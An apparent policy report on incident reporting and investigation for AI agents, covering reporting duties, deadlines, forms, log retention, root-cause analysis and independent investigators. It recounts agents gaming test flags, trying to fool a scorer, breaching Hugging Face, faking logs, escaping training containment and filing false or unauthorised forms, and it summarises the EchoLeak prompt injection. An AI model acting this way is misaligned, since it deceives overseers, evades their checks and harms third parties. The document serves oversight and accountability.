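Experience in other industries suggests that the mandatory channel will bring in most of the reports from companies. According to one analysis cited by Wei and Heim, device manufacturers that are legally required to report submit about 90% of the reports in MedWatch, the US database for problems with medical products. By contrast, only 23 of about 800 American railway companies joined a voluntary scheme modelled on NASA's aviation system, even though NASA runs both. Frontier developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to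 share technical details, so they may respond to a voluntary scheme more like the railways than the airlines.

The Future of Life Institute describes an agreement involving Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, though it is unclear how it works in practice. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes this kind of sharing from incident reporting, which involves a formal notification. Sharing can be informal and limited to what the parties agree is useful, so it can't replace a duty to report.

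The best place to collect citizens' reports may be the organisation they already deal with. In a European survey cited by Wei and Heim, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer, and 10% told a government agency. A patient who finds a false statement in a medical record will probably complain to the clinic. If the law required clinics to pass on serious complaints about AI, the regulator would receive them even from patients who didn't know it existed.

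Separate reporting channels can still share a single point of intake. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center takes reports of oil spills, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea, then sends each to the right agency. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a similar federal hub for AI incidents, probably run by the standards institute NIST, that would take reports from companies, researchers and the public.

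If everyone reports to the same hub, some incidents will be reported more than once, but the duplicates can be useful. In the US aviation regulator's database of wildlife collisions, air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7% that also came from other sources. If Hugging Face and OpenAI had both reported to one hub in July 2026, it could have linked the attack on Hugging Face, which had no known source, to OpenAI, whose agents had been behaving oddly.

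### How many reports a regulator can read

The main objection to broad reporting duties is that they overwhelm the regulator with trivial reports. Suppose companies submit 20,000 flagged events a year and each takes two hours to review. The reviews would take 40,000 hours a year, which is the work of 25 full-time reviewers at about 1,600 hours each.

If the regulator fully reviewed only the most serious 2%, it would have 400 cases and 800 hours of work, or half of one person's time. But somebody has to find those 400. A three-minute look at every report would add 1,000 hours. All the figures in the table are invented:

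| Arrangement | Hours a year | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Full review of all 20,000 | 40,000 | 25 |
| Full review of the top 2%, already sorted | 800 | 0.5 |
| Quick look at all 20,000, then full review of the top 2% | 1,800 | 1.1 |
| The same, plus full review of the next 2% | 2,600 | 1.6 |

The next 2% is worth reviewing because sorting is imperfect. Suppose 100 of the events are serious and the quick look catches 90 of them. The other ten remain among the 19,600 reports that nobody reads in full. If the regulator checked a random 1% of those reports, it would have only about a one in ten chance of finding any of the ten. It would probably do better to check the 400 that came closest to the cut-off.

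A national government could afford 25 reviewers, but the number it needs depends heavily on what companies have to send. Anthropic's search of its own records in 2026 initially flagged 9.2 million transcripts. If each took two hours to review, a regulator would need 11,500 people. Companies therefore have to do the first round of sorting.

The usual answer is to divide events into tiers by severity. Companies would report the most serious events individually within days, and the rest in a quarterly summary that counts each kind of event. The summary should also give the number of agent tasks or test runs, so the regulator can calculate a rate. The EU's arrangements for the largest models already include some of this. According to act legal, a developer can group similar incidents in one report if it meets the deadline for the earliest, and its final report must include any patterns that may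 be connected to the incident, such as aggregate data on near misses.

Summaries also address the best argument for collecting everything, which is that harms that look trivial one at a time can be severe in total. Sidhu and colleagues note that some researchers favour wide reporting for this reason. A count can reveal such harms without anyone reading 19,600 reports.

A company might still put its embarrassing failures in the lowest tier. The regulator can reduce this risk by writing the criteria itself. It can also wait until the company has filed its summary, then choose a few records from each category to see in full.

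### Testing the criteria on real cases

Tiers help only if the criteria for the top one identify the right events. Gomez and colleagues tested this in 2026 with a flowchart of eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response. The criteria include whether AI was a cause, whether the event is on a short list for immediate escalation, whether it shares a root cause with earlier incidents, and how severe the harm is.

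They then ran ten incidents through the flowchart, asking where each would have triggered a response and what evidence was available at the time. They also varied details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the result would change. Five incidents led to escalation, two to a lower-level alert, and three to no action.

The criteria worked well on sudden, severe events in which AI had an obvious role. State-sponsored hackers had used Anthropic's coding tool to speed up an espionage campaign against critical infrastructure, and this triggered immediate escalation. The criteria discarded these three cases:

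- **An alleged plot to use the poison ricin in India:** nobody had confirmed that AI was involved.
- **The Israeli military's reported use of AI to select targets:** existing rules exclude military systems.
- **A school shooting:** OpenAI allegedly didn't alert the authorities after its systems flagged the attacker's violent conversations. The AI had not caused the shooting.

The school shooting is the most troubling omission for someone designing a reporting regime. If the allegation is true, a company detected a danger and failed to pass on the warning. A regulator would want to know that, even though no AI system malfunctioned. A criterion limited to harm caused by AI will miss such cases.

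Harm that builds up gradually was also difficult to assess. The sexualised images made with Grok and the psychological harm from chatbots looked minor when assessed one image or conversation at a time. They led to escalation only after Gomez and colleagues grouped related events. Even then, both cases reached level 3 on the five-level severity scale in several categories of harm, but neither reached level 4 in any. The flowchart requires level 4 for escalation, so the decision to escalate seems to have depended on the assessors' judgement as well as the written scale.

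The study criticises current laws for some of the same gaps. The EU and California mostly require confirmed harm and assess incidents one by one. The study also finds the EU's "serious harm" too vague for a developer to test against its own data, and California's thresholds for catastrophic risk too high to catch moderate harm. It prefers the approach of the EU's rules for financial firms, which use several measurable thresholds, such as 100,000 affected clients, a disruption of more than 24 hours, or costs above €100,000.

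Gomez and colleagues propose that developers report ongoing harm when its rate changes abnormally. OpenAI has disclosed that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. If the limit were 0.08% (a hypothetical figure), OpenAI would have to report once about 70,000 more people were affected. This would give the regulator a usable trigger, but it would treat the present 500,000 as normal. Someone other than the developer should therefore decide what baseline is acceptable.

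The evidence is thin. Gomez and colleagues chose the ten cases and wrote the criteria, and they acknowledge that other assessors might have reached different results. They were also testing for international escalation, which should have a higher threshold than a report to a national regulator. They didn't include many trivial events, so we can't tell from the study how many false alarms the criteria would produce.

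### When the clock starts

A deadline can run from when the event occurred, when the company detected it, or when the company confirmed that the event met the legal definition. The false murder tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police illustrates the difference. For the table, suppose Anthropic took until October 2, 2026, to confirm what had happened.

| Clock starts at | Date | 72-hour deadline | 15-day deadline |
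|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | July 18 | July 21 | August 2 |
| Detection | September 28 | October 1 | October 13 |
| Confirmation (invented date) | October 2 | October 5 | October 17 |

Anthropic told the police on October 7. If the same deadlines had applied to telling the victim, notice on that date would have been six days late under a 72-hour limit from detection, but on time under a 15-day limit.

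If the reporting clock starts when an incident occurs, the deadline may pass before the company knows about it. The 72 hours would have run out 69 days before Anthropic knew about the tip. If the clock starts at confirmation, a company can delay the deadline by continuing to investigate. New York allows 72 hours from confirmation, and California allows 15 days from discovery. If a developer took 14 days to confirm an incident, New York's deadline would fall 17 days after discovery, two days later than California's, even though 72 hours looks much stricter.

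The deadline for a first report is best counted from detection, as long as that report can be incomplete. Very short deadlines are workable if the form requires little information. Dixon and Frase note that US banks have 36 hours to notify their regulator of a cyber incident, and that federal agencies have one hour to alert the government's cybersecurity agency.

A reporting deadline that starts at detection doesn't make a company look for incidents. The law could also set a deadline for checking the logs of agents that have access to real websites. If Anthropic had been required to review them within seven days, it would have had to find the tip by July 25 and report it by July 28. Companies should also have to give the dates of occurrence and detection on the form, so that the regulator can see which ones take months to notice incidents.

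### What the form should ask

Three published designs for a reporting form divide up the same event differently. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) present the OECD's version in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*. They collected 88 possible criteria from four existing resources, kept the ten that appeared in at least three of them, and added 19 others. Only seven of the 29 are mandatory. The EU column below refers to the template for the largest general-purpose models.

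| | OECD | EU | CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 29 criteria, 7 mandatory | 9 items, 7 due in the first report | 9 components |
| Dates | Optional | Start and end, or best estimates | Start and end |
| AI system | Name, version and developer optional | Model, and evidence that it was involved | Technical documents about the system, model and data |
| Harm | Type and severity mandatory | Harm and who suffered it | Type, plus seven severity factors |
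| Cause | How the system relates to the incident | Chain of events first, root cause later | Technical and other contributing factors |

The OECD's mandatory items are a title, a description, the AI system's link to the incident, the submitter's details, supporting material, severity and type of harm. A submitter could complete all seven without giving a date or naming the system. That makes sense for a form meant for anyone, since a patient may not know which model a clinic uses. It would be a poor minimum for a developer, who can look up the date and the system's name. Perset and colleagues leave room for regulators to make more of the criteria mandatory.

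CSET's list would help an investigator most, but parts of it would take too long to fill in for a first report. It includes an ethical impact assessment and severity factors, such as whether the harm can be remedied, that a company may not know for months.

The EU's template suits a developer's first report best, because it separates what happened from why it happened. Developers have to record which information is missing. But according to act legal, the template lacks a field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. Sidhu and colleagues add that "end date" could mean the day the company fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. Their own template labels each report as initial, follow-up or final, and has reporters mark dates and figures as known, estimated or unknown.

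A first report on the false murder tip, filed on October 1, might have looked like the one below. The filing date, suspected cause and planned response are invented, but the other facts later became public.

| Field | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Report type | First report | Known |
| Reporter | Anthropic, which developed and ran the model | Known |
| Occurred | July 18, 2026 | Known |
| Detected | September 28, 2026, in test logs | Known |
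| System | Claude Haiku 4.5, carrying out example tasks on web pages | Known |
| What happened | The model sent a false witness tip to a police website about unsolved murders | Known |
| Affected party | Philadelphia Police Department | Known |
| Suspected cause | Instructions that did not forbid filling in forms | Estimated |
| Planned response | Tell the police; search other runs for submitted forms | Known |
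| Effect on police work | Whether anyone acted on the tip | **Later report** |
| Incident or near miss | Depends on the effect on police work | **Later report** |
| Similar events | Number of other forms submitted | **Later report** |
| Root cause | Why the model invented a sighting | **Later report** |

Anthropic could not have told from its own logs whether this was an incident or a near miss. Only the police knew that their system had marked the tip as spam and that no detective had followed it up. If the law had covered only actual harm, Anthropic would have had to ask the police to find out whether it had to report. If the law had also covered near misses, Anthropic could have filed the report straight away and added the police's answer in an update four weeks later, the interval in the EU's Code of Practice.

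## Keeping the evidence and investigating the causes

Developers can usually establish what an agent did long before they can explain why. To explain why Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a tip about a sighting it had invented, an investigator would need the model's instructions, the web page it was working on and the reasoning it wrote before it filled in the form. Anthropic still had its test logs when it found the tip 72 days later. If it had deleted them after 30 days, nobody could have worked out the cause, and Anthropic might never have learned about the tip.

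### What an investigator needs

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that public incident databases lack most of the material that would explain an agent's behaviour, because developers hold it privately and much of it is sensitive. The paper recommends that developers keep logs of the agent's actions, system documentation, and information about the tools it used. The table adds a record of what people decided.

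| Record | What it can show | Why it may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Activity log: prompts, web pages, reasoning, actions and times | What the agent saw and did, in order | The company deleted it, or the agent's computer reset partway through |
| Exact model version and settings | Whether the behaviour recurs in a rerun | The company updated or withdrew the model |
| Instructions, including the developer's standing ones | Whether anyone told the agent to do it, or failed to forbid it | The company treats them as a trade secret |
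| Permissions and the state of each tool | What the agent could reach, and how it got access | The user has this information and the developer doesn't |
| Human decisions | Who saw a warning, and who let the work continue | People decided in a call and wrote nothing down |

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, counts prompts, outputs, tool calls and document searches among the minimum that any organisation should keep.

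Agents can also tamper with the evidence. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined about 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face breach. In more than 7% of them, the agent had faked part of the record by making it look as though it had run a different command. The fakes they found were small tests and easy to spot. Greenblatt (2026) adds, in a summary under the same title, that agents altered some logs they could reach, though the transcripts did not come from those logs. A developer should therefore store its logs on a system that its agents can't write to.

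*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, the federal guidance that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026, covers evidence in the fifth of its ten practices, "Collect, Retain, and Analyze Evidence". This practice belongs to the response stage, after an organisation has detected an incident. But an organisation can only retain what it has recorded, so some of the earlier practices matter just as much for evidence, such as routing agents' internet access through a monitored gateway and securing the monitors themselves. CISA has given federal agencies similar advice about ordinary cyberattacks. *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (Zorz, 2026) reports that CISA wants agencies to plan their logging around whether they could use the logs during an attack.

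In the October guidance, the agencies recommend running agents on single-use computers where possible, which makes it harder for agents to leave messages for one another. But if a company wipes such a computer after each run without first copying the records elsewhere, it also destroys any evidence the agent left there.

### Sorting the causes

Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of an agent incident into three groups:

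- **System factors** come from how the developer built the agent. They include its training data and feedback, its training methods, its standing instructions (the "system prompt") and its scaffolding, the code that connects the model to its tools.
- **Contextual factors** come from the particular job, such as an ambiguous task, a broken tool or a web page with false information.
- **Cognitive errors** are failures in how the agent handled the job. It may overlook something, misunderstand it, choose a bad course of action, or carry out a good one badly.

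"Cognitive" here describes the agent's observable behaviour, without implying a human-like mind. Cognitive errors are the causes closest to the harm, but system and contextual factors make them more likely, so an investigator has to trace the errors back to those factors.

Ezell and colleagues apply this to EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft's office assistant, 365 Copilot. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data. The system factor was software that neither filtered the email nor blocked the outgoing data, and the contextual factor was a hostile email in the inbox. The cognitive error is less clear. The model may have mistaken the attacker's text for a request from its user, or recognised that it wasn't one and obeyed anyway. The model's written reasoning might show which, but it doesn't always match how a model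 reaches its output.

The same method can be applied to the visa applications that Anthropic's agents filed with the State Department, using the facts that Cross and EconoTimes reported:

| Kind of factor | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| System | The agents could reach the real website | Whether the scaffolding lacked a block on real sites or the block failed; whether training had rewarded finishing a task over stopping |
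| Contextual | The practice environments failed to load | Why they failed; what the instructions said to do if that happened |
| Cognitive | The agents submitted real forms, incomplete | Whether they missed the signs that the site was real, or noticed and carried on |
| Human decisions | The agents filed one form in May and 19 in August | Whether anyone saw the May form before August; whose job it was to look |

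Clearer labels on practice sites might help if the agents didn't realise that the site was real. If they realised and carried on, labels would do nothing, and Anthropic would have to change the training or block the site. The jump from one form to 19 also needs explaining. Anthropic may have run the task more often in August, used a newer model, or had more trouble with its practice environments. A count of the runs and a log of changes to the system would help to distinguish between these explanations.

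The row on human decisions doesn't fit the three groups. Ezell and colleagues took their approach partly from aviation, where a widely used scheme covers the organisation and its supervisors before the pilot's mistake, but their own categories mostly concern the agent and its surroundings. An investigator who used only those categories could explain thoroughly why the agents filed the forms without asking why nobody stopped them after the first one.

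### When the same test gives a different result

Investigators often check an explanation by recreating the event. In its advice on incident response, Microsoft warns that this is harder with AI, because the same prompt may produce a different output the next day. One rerun therefore proves little, but investigators can rerun the prompt many times to see how often a behaviour occurs and what changes it.

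Suppose an investigator reran the visa task 200 times with a practice environment that wouldn't load, and the agent went to the real site in 30 runs. Suppose the investigator then added an instruction to stop if the environment failed, and the agent went there in only two of 200 runs. The missing instruction would then look like an important cause, even though nobody could prove that it caused the agent to visit the real site on any particular day in August.

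Rare behaviour takes far more work to reproduce. If an agent misbehaved in one run in 1,000, an investigator would need about 3,000 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing the misbehaviour once. The reruns also require the original model and a safe copy of the websites it visited. Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers set up secure programmes, on their own premises if necessary, in which investigators can use the exact version of the model involved.

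### Tracing an agent to its operator

If the victim notices an incident first, nobody can look at the agent's logs until somebody works out whose agent it was. Tracing it usually takes four steps:

1. The victim saves the time, network address, account and content of each request.
2. The company that owns the address or account looks up which customer was using it at that time.
3. If that customer runs agents, it searches its logs for a matching request.
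4. The matching log identifies the run, the model and the instructions.

In the Hugging Face case, the evidence led to other victims, because the agents had been working partly from a hijacked application and somebody else's account. OpenAI connected its agents to the incident when it found Hugging Face's credentials among their files. The Philadelphia police had even less evidence to trace, because the model left the form's name and contact fields empty, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

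Banks have a related problem when customers let an agent manage their money. Greig and Smalley (2026) report in *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems* that several US banks have said they can't tell whether an agent in an account is rogue or working for the customer. Blocking all agents to keep out thieves would therefore also stop legitimate ones.

Operators could help by signing their agents' requests. An operator would keep a secret digital key, publish a matching public one, and attach a code to each request that only the secret key could produce. Any website could then check the code and see which company was responsible. If Anthropic's test agents had signed their requests and the State Department's site had checked for signatures, the site could have rejected all 20 visa forms automatically.

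Signatures would help less with break-ins. An agent that gets around its operator's gateway can send unsigned requests, as can any criminal. Websites could treat unsigned automated traffic with more suspicion, but this would also affect hobbyists and small companies whose agents do no harm. A signature that named the customer would let websites track people, so it should contain only the operator's name and a run number. The operator could then look up the customer if an investigator had good reason to ask.

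### The privacy cost of keeping logs

The records that explain an incident often contain information people would rather not have kept. An AI scribe's recording of a medical appointment is the best evidence of whether the patient mentioned psychedelic mushrooms, but it may also contain everything else the patient told the doctor. If the clinic deletes the recording once the notes are filed, it protects the patient's privacy but loses the means to prove the notes wrong.

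In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers opt out of storage entirely. A 30-day limit would be too short for many of the incidents disclosed in 2026. If it had applied to Anthropic's tests, the company would have deleted the log of the false tip on August 17, six weeks before anyone found it, and the log of the January intrusion in February.

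Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping logs for a default period that companies can extend when an incident needs investigating. They would also keep logs longer where incidents are more likely or could be more severe, for example when an agent can spend a user's money. This is a sensible compromise, but an extension helps only if somebody notices the incident before the default period ends.

A regulator could also set different rules for test logs and customer logs. Most of the agent incidents described earlier happened in tests, where the logs usually contain far less about private individuals. Developers could keep test logs for two years or more with little risk to privacy, apart from any data the agents had stolen. Companies could keep full customer conversations briefly and a bare list of the agent's actions for longer. The list would show that an agent had submitted a form to a police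 website, though perhaps not why.

### METR's investigation at OpenAI

Companies largely control the inquiries into their own agents, which can go badly for victims. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents breached a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, a government agency, in June 2026, and that OpenAI found out in August. Australia's prime minister said OpenAI didn't notify him until September 10, when it sent its findings to a general government inbox.

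According to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI engaged outside advisers after the breach, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its main findings. On July 29, it also reached an agreement with METR for a separate investigation of the agents' behaviour. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt came from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models.

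They spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. OpenAI had planned only the first visit, but invited them back after they raised questions about the data. On the first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts, and by the end they had about 1,300, including the agents' raw reasoning. They also had more than 70,000 messages and files from an unauthorised message board, and spoke at some length to nine OpenAI researchers.

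#### What it found

About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another were using the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake, because the security flaw they were supposed to use was unexploitable. Within hours they had worked out how the test generated its flags, so they could produce the right answers without doing the tasks.

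The agents held back those answers because they had read a paper about the test and assumed that an automatic scorer would check their transcripts for cheating. They spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had never switched on such a check. Describing the attack simply as a search for the answers leaves out most of this. In the framework's terms, the broken tasks were a contextual factor and the mistaken belief about the scorer was an error of understanding. Fixing the tasks might have removed one motive for the attack, but it wouldn't have stopped the agents from communicating.

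#### What it could not examine

The agreement covered seven questions about the agents, one of them added at OpenAI's request. It excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, how OpenAI investigated it and what OpenAI planned to fix. It also left out how training had produced the behaviour, and the agents' later takeover of some of OpenAI's systems. The public therefore depends on OpenAI's own account of why its staff let the tests continue after the June warning.

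Wijk and colleagues couldn't query the research model that did most of the damage, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. They could ask for more data but not search OpenAI's systems themselves. Because the transcripts were so long, the investigators had agents do most of the reading. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one of the two models in the attack. One agent missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described a malicious code change without making clear that it was deceptive. The investigators couldn't rule out that Sol had deliberately misled them, though they saw no sign of it.

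OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report. The private version contained more than 100 excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. Wijk and colleagues state that they disclosed in the report any other removal that was important to their conclusions. They also admit that METR depends on good relations with developers, and that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in. These concerns affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their findings.

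Johnson reported in October that critics think developers rely too much on a few little-known organisations, such as METR and Redwood, instead of established security firms. The objection is weaker here because OpenAI also used CrowdStrike. A firm that mainly investigates human hackers also seems unlikely to have explained the agents' fear of an imaginary scorer. The terms of access were a more serious weakness than the investigators' qualifications.

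Anthropic's assessment of its own intrusions had the opposite strengths. The company could search every transcript and rerun the models involved, and the reruns undermined its first, more flattering account. But nobody outside Anthropic chose the questions or decided what to publish. The January intrusion was discovered only while staff were gathering records for METR, so even a company that investigates itself in good faith benefits when an outsider needs to see its records.

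### How crash investigators work

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is the usual model for an independent investigator. It investigates civil aviation accidents and serious accidents on roads, railways, pipelines and water. Congress separated it completely from the Department of Transportation in 1975, because a regulator's own mistakes may contribute to a crash. The president nominates its five members and the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party.

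The board can enter an accident site, examine wreckage and records, and issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to hand over evidence or testify. It asks manufacturers, airlines and unions to lend it technical staff, who work under its supervision. It doesn't let their lawyers or insurers take part, and it writes the conclusions itself.

The board's reports give a "probable cause" but don't decide who is legally to blame. By law, nobody can use its conclusions in a lawsuit for damages, but victims can still use its investigators' factual reports, which contain most of the evidence. This makes it safer for an engineer to be frank about a design mistake, though the board can't promise that prosecutors won't get involved.

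The NTSB has already investigated a fatal failure involving AI. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software repeatedly changed how it classified her and was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The safety driver was looking at a phone. The board gave the driver's inattention as the probable cause, and named Uber's poor oversight of its drivers and Arizona's weak oversight of testing among the contributing factors. Prosecutors brought a separate criminal case against the driver.

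An inquiry limited to the software, like METR's seven questions about the agents, would have missed the driver, the company and the state.

### The end of the Cyber Safety Review Board

The United States briefly had a similar body for cyberattacks. The Department of Homeland Security set up the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022 under an executive order from President Biden. Its members were officials and private experts who kept their ordinary jobs, some of them at technology companies. It couldn't issue subpoenas, so it depended on cooperation.

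The US Cyber Safety Review Board's 2024 report on Microsoft shows how persistent outside investigators can get a company to correct its account of an incident. Chinese hackers had used a stolen Microsoft key to read US officials' email. Microsoft published a likely explanation of the theft in September 2023, then told the board in November that the explanation was inaccurate. It didn't correct the public version until March 2024, after the board had asked about it repeatedly. Microsoft never established how the hackers got the key, partly because it no longer had the logs.

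In January 2025, at the start of President Trump's second term, the department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including this board. The board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telecoms companies, and never published its findings. Because the board was created by executive order rather than an act of Congress, the administration could end its work without anyone else's approval.

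An act of Congress gives stronger but incomplete protection. By law, a president can remove an NTSB member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but President Trump dismissed one, Alvin Brown, in May 2025.

### Proposals for an AI investigator

In September 2026 Senator Ed Markey introduced a bill to create a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations, which copies much of the NTSB's design. According to Johnson, it would have five members with five-year terms, no more than three from one party. It could subpoena witnesses, would employ engineers and forensic experts, and would not assign legal fault. The table compares it with the other investigators:

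| Investigator | Who sets the scope | Can it demand evidence? | Who writes the conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at OpenAI | METR and OpenAI, by agreement | No | METR, subject to OpenAI's redactions |
| Anthropic, on itself | Anthropic | It already has it | Anthropic |
| NTSB | The board, within the law | Yes | The board |
| Cyber Safety Review Board | The board and the government | No | The board |
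| Markey's proposed board | The board, within the law | Yes | The board |

Under the bill, the board would examine hacks by AI agents that affect federal information systems or critical infrastructure, as well as near misses. It might not have had clear authority over the Hugging Face case, because Hugging Face is a private website, or over the visa forms, which reached a federal site but were not obviously a hack. The federal guidance's definition of a control incident would cover both.

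A second proposal came in November, after a series of outages, when members of both parties backed a bill to create a cyber and AI review board (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*).

Finding qualified staff may be the hardest part. Few people can interpret thousands of agent transcripts, and AI companies can pay them far more than a government can. But the board wouldn't need to investigate every incident. If it took ten cases a year and each occupied five people for six months, it would need 25 full-time investigators. Model access on the scale METR used would add about $4 million a year. The board could also borrow company engineers under supervision, as the NTSB does, although the engineers would know more about the system than their supervisors.

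Trade secrets are easier to handle. The NTSB listens to cockpit recordings but is not allowed to release the audio, only a written transcript of the relevant parts. An AI board could likewise read a model's raw reasoning and publish a summary. Unlike in METR's arrangement, the board would decide what to leave out, after hearing the company's objections.

AI incidents are hard to reproduce, which is a reason to investigate them quickly. As soon as it opened a case, a board could order the company to preserve the model, its logs and the test environment. OpenAI may have been right to lock away a model that had broken into another company, but a board could have arranged supervised tests on it. NTSB inquiries often take a year or more, and by then an AI developer may have replaced the model several times. The NTSB usually publishes preliminary facts within about a month, and it would be good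 for an AI board to do the same.

Compulsory investigation could also make companies less willing to cooperate voluntarily. OpenAI gave METR more than it had originally agreed to, but a company facing a subpoena might hand over only what the order required. Invited researchers explained the agents' behaviour well, so a new board should keep using them. The board would most need its own powers for the questions OpenAI excluded, such as why people ignored warnings and how good the safeguards were, because a company has the least reason to invite outsiders to answer those.

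Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Their majorities in the next Congress improve the chances of a bill, but they don't have the two-thirds needed in each chamber to override a veto on their own. From January, congressional committees can demand documents and testimony without any new law, and Markey has joked about how many subpoenas there will be. Hearings could uncover a good deal, but they are a poor setting for learning from a mistake, because an engineer who expects to be blamed on television will probably say as little as possible.

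## Turning findings into changes

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents got back onto the internet a day after the company made repairs and restarted its tests. After the agents broke into Hugging Face, the company began strengthening its defences again. Then on September 20 an agent in a training run got past the internet restrictions and used a public chatbot. In October OpenAI said it would cut off all internet access for frontier models during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*).

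The first repair may not work even when the cause is known, and the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) warns that this is a particular problem with AI. A patch can often close an ordinary security hole, but fixing one case of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system reads, may not stop the next attacker, who can word the instructions differently. In their October guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA tell companies to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently. Removing the live connection is therefore more dependable than blocking one route to it, though it also stops models from practising on real websites.

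### Checking that a fix works

A corrective action needs an owner, a deadline and a test that it could fail. A record for the September escape might look like this. The owner, deadline, pass mark and follow-up are invented:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | An agent reached a public chatbot from a training run |
| Action | Train frontier models without live internet access |
| Owner | Head of research security |
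| Deadline | Before training resumes |
| Test | Strong models try to get out |
| Pass mark | Every route they find is closed, and a second attempt finds no more |
| Follow-up | Repeat every three months and after any major change |

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes a test of this kind, in which the company used its strongest models to attack the new containment. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines (simulated computers meant to confine whatever runs inside them), new paths to the internet, and ways to communicate between tasks that should have been isolated. This is better evidence than a promise that the hole is closed, because the test was hard enough to expose weaknesses. But OpenAI designed the test and judged the result. An outside team could check whether the company had set the pass mark too low.

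The NTSB, the American crash investigator, offers a model for following up in public. It can't order anyone to carry out its recommendations. It addresses each one to a named organisation, publishes the reply, and marks the recommendation as open or closed and the response as acceptable or unacceptable. The transportation secretary has 90 days to answer recommendations sent to the department. By the NTSB's own count, recipients have acted on roughly four in five of its recommendations. An AI regulator could keep a similar list without any power to punish. A company that had ignored a recommendation for two years would then have to explain itself to customers and insurers.

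### Warning other developers

A fix at one company does nothing for a rival with the same weakness. The main channel for warnings between developers is an agreement that six companies signed in March 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* says that it covers three kinds of information:

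- vulnerabilities, such as ways to bypass a model's safeguards
- threats, such as attempts to steal or tamper with a model
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons or acting autonomously

Recipients may use what they learn only for safety and security, for example to improve their monitoring. The Forum also set up legal arrangements to protect trade secrets and comply with competition law, which partly addresses the worry that rivals could use safety talks to form a cartel.

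In July, Anthropic could have used the Forum to warn OpenAI about Mythos 5's behaviour, but not to warn the UK AI Security Institute, which was testing the same model, because the arrangement didn't include governments. The Forum says it wants to add other developers and explore sharing with governments.

The other limit is the subject matter. A model's skill at hacking clearly fits the third category. It is less clear that a company would have to share that a testing partner had left internet access on, or that on-call staff had dismissed an alert. Those were among the summer's most useful lessons. The Frontier Model Forum calls its first-year results promising and says they led to concrete improvements, but it gives no examples or numbers that would let outsiders check.

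The Forum also argues that companies will share less if sharing triggers a legal duty to report. That is probably true, but companies could use a forum exempt from every duty to keep bad news within the industry. A law could provide that telling the Forum about an incident neither creates a duty to report it nor removes one.

### Starting with security incidents

McGregor advises governments that want to run their own reporting channel to start with AI security incidents and widen the scope later. Governments already know how to handle security data. The CVE system, for example, gives each publicly known software vulnerability its own number, so that people can tell whether they are discussing the same flaw. Most people also accept that sharing security data serves both companies and the public.

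Records of harm are more contentious because people can use them to sue. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with roughly 2,000 other lawsuits waiting on the outcome. McGregor expects powerful companies to resist a government collection of records that adds to their liabilities. Companies are advised to have their own lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements, so that engineers can learn from them without a document that a court could demand.

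Starting with security would cover six of the eight agent cases described in detail earlier, because those six were break-ins or attempted break-ins. It would probably leave out the other two, the visa forms and the false murder tip. It would cover everyday harm less well. None of the five entries on the AI Incident Database's front page in September 2026 was clearly a security incident, and the medical scribe's invented note certainly wasn't. McGregor wants governments to label the data "AI security-incident data" so that nobody mistakes it for a record of all AI harm.

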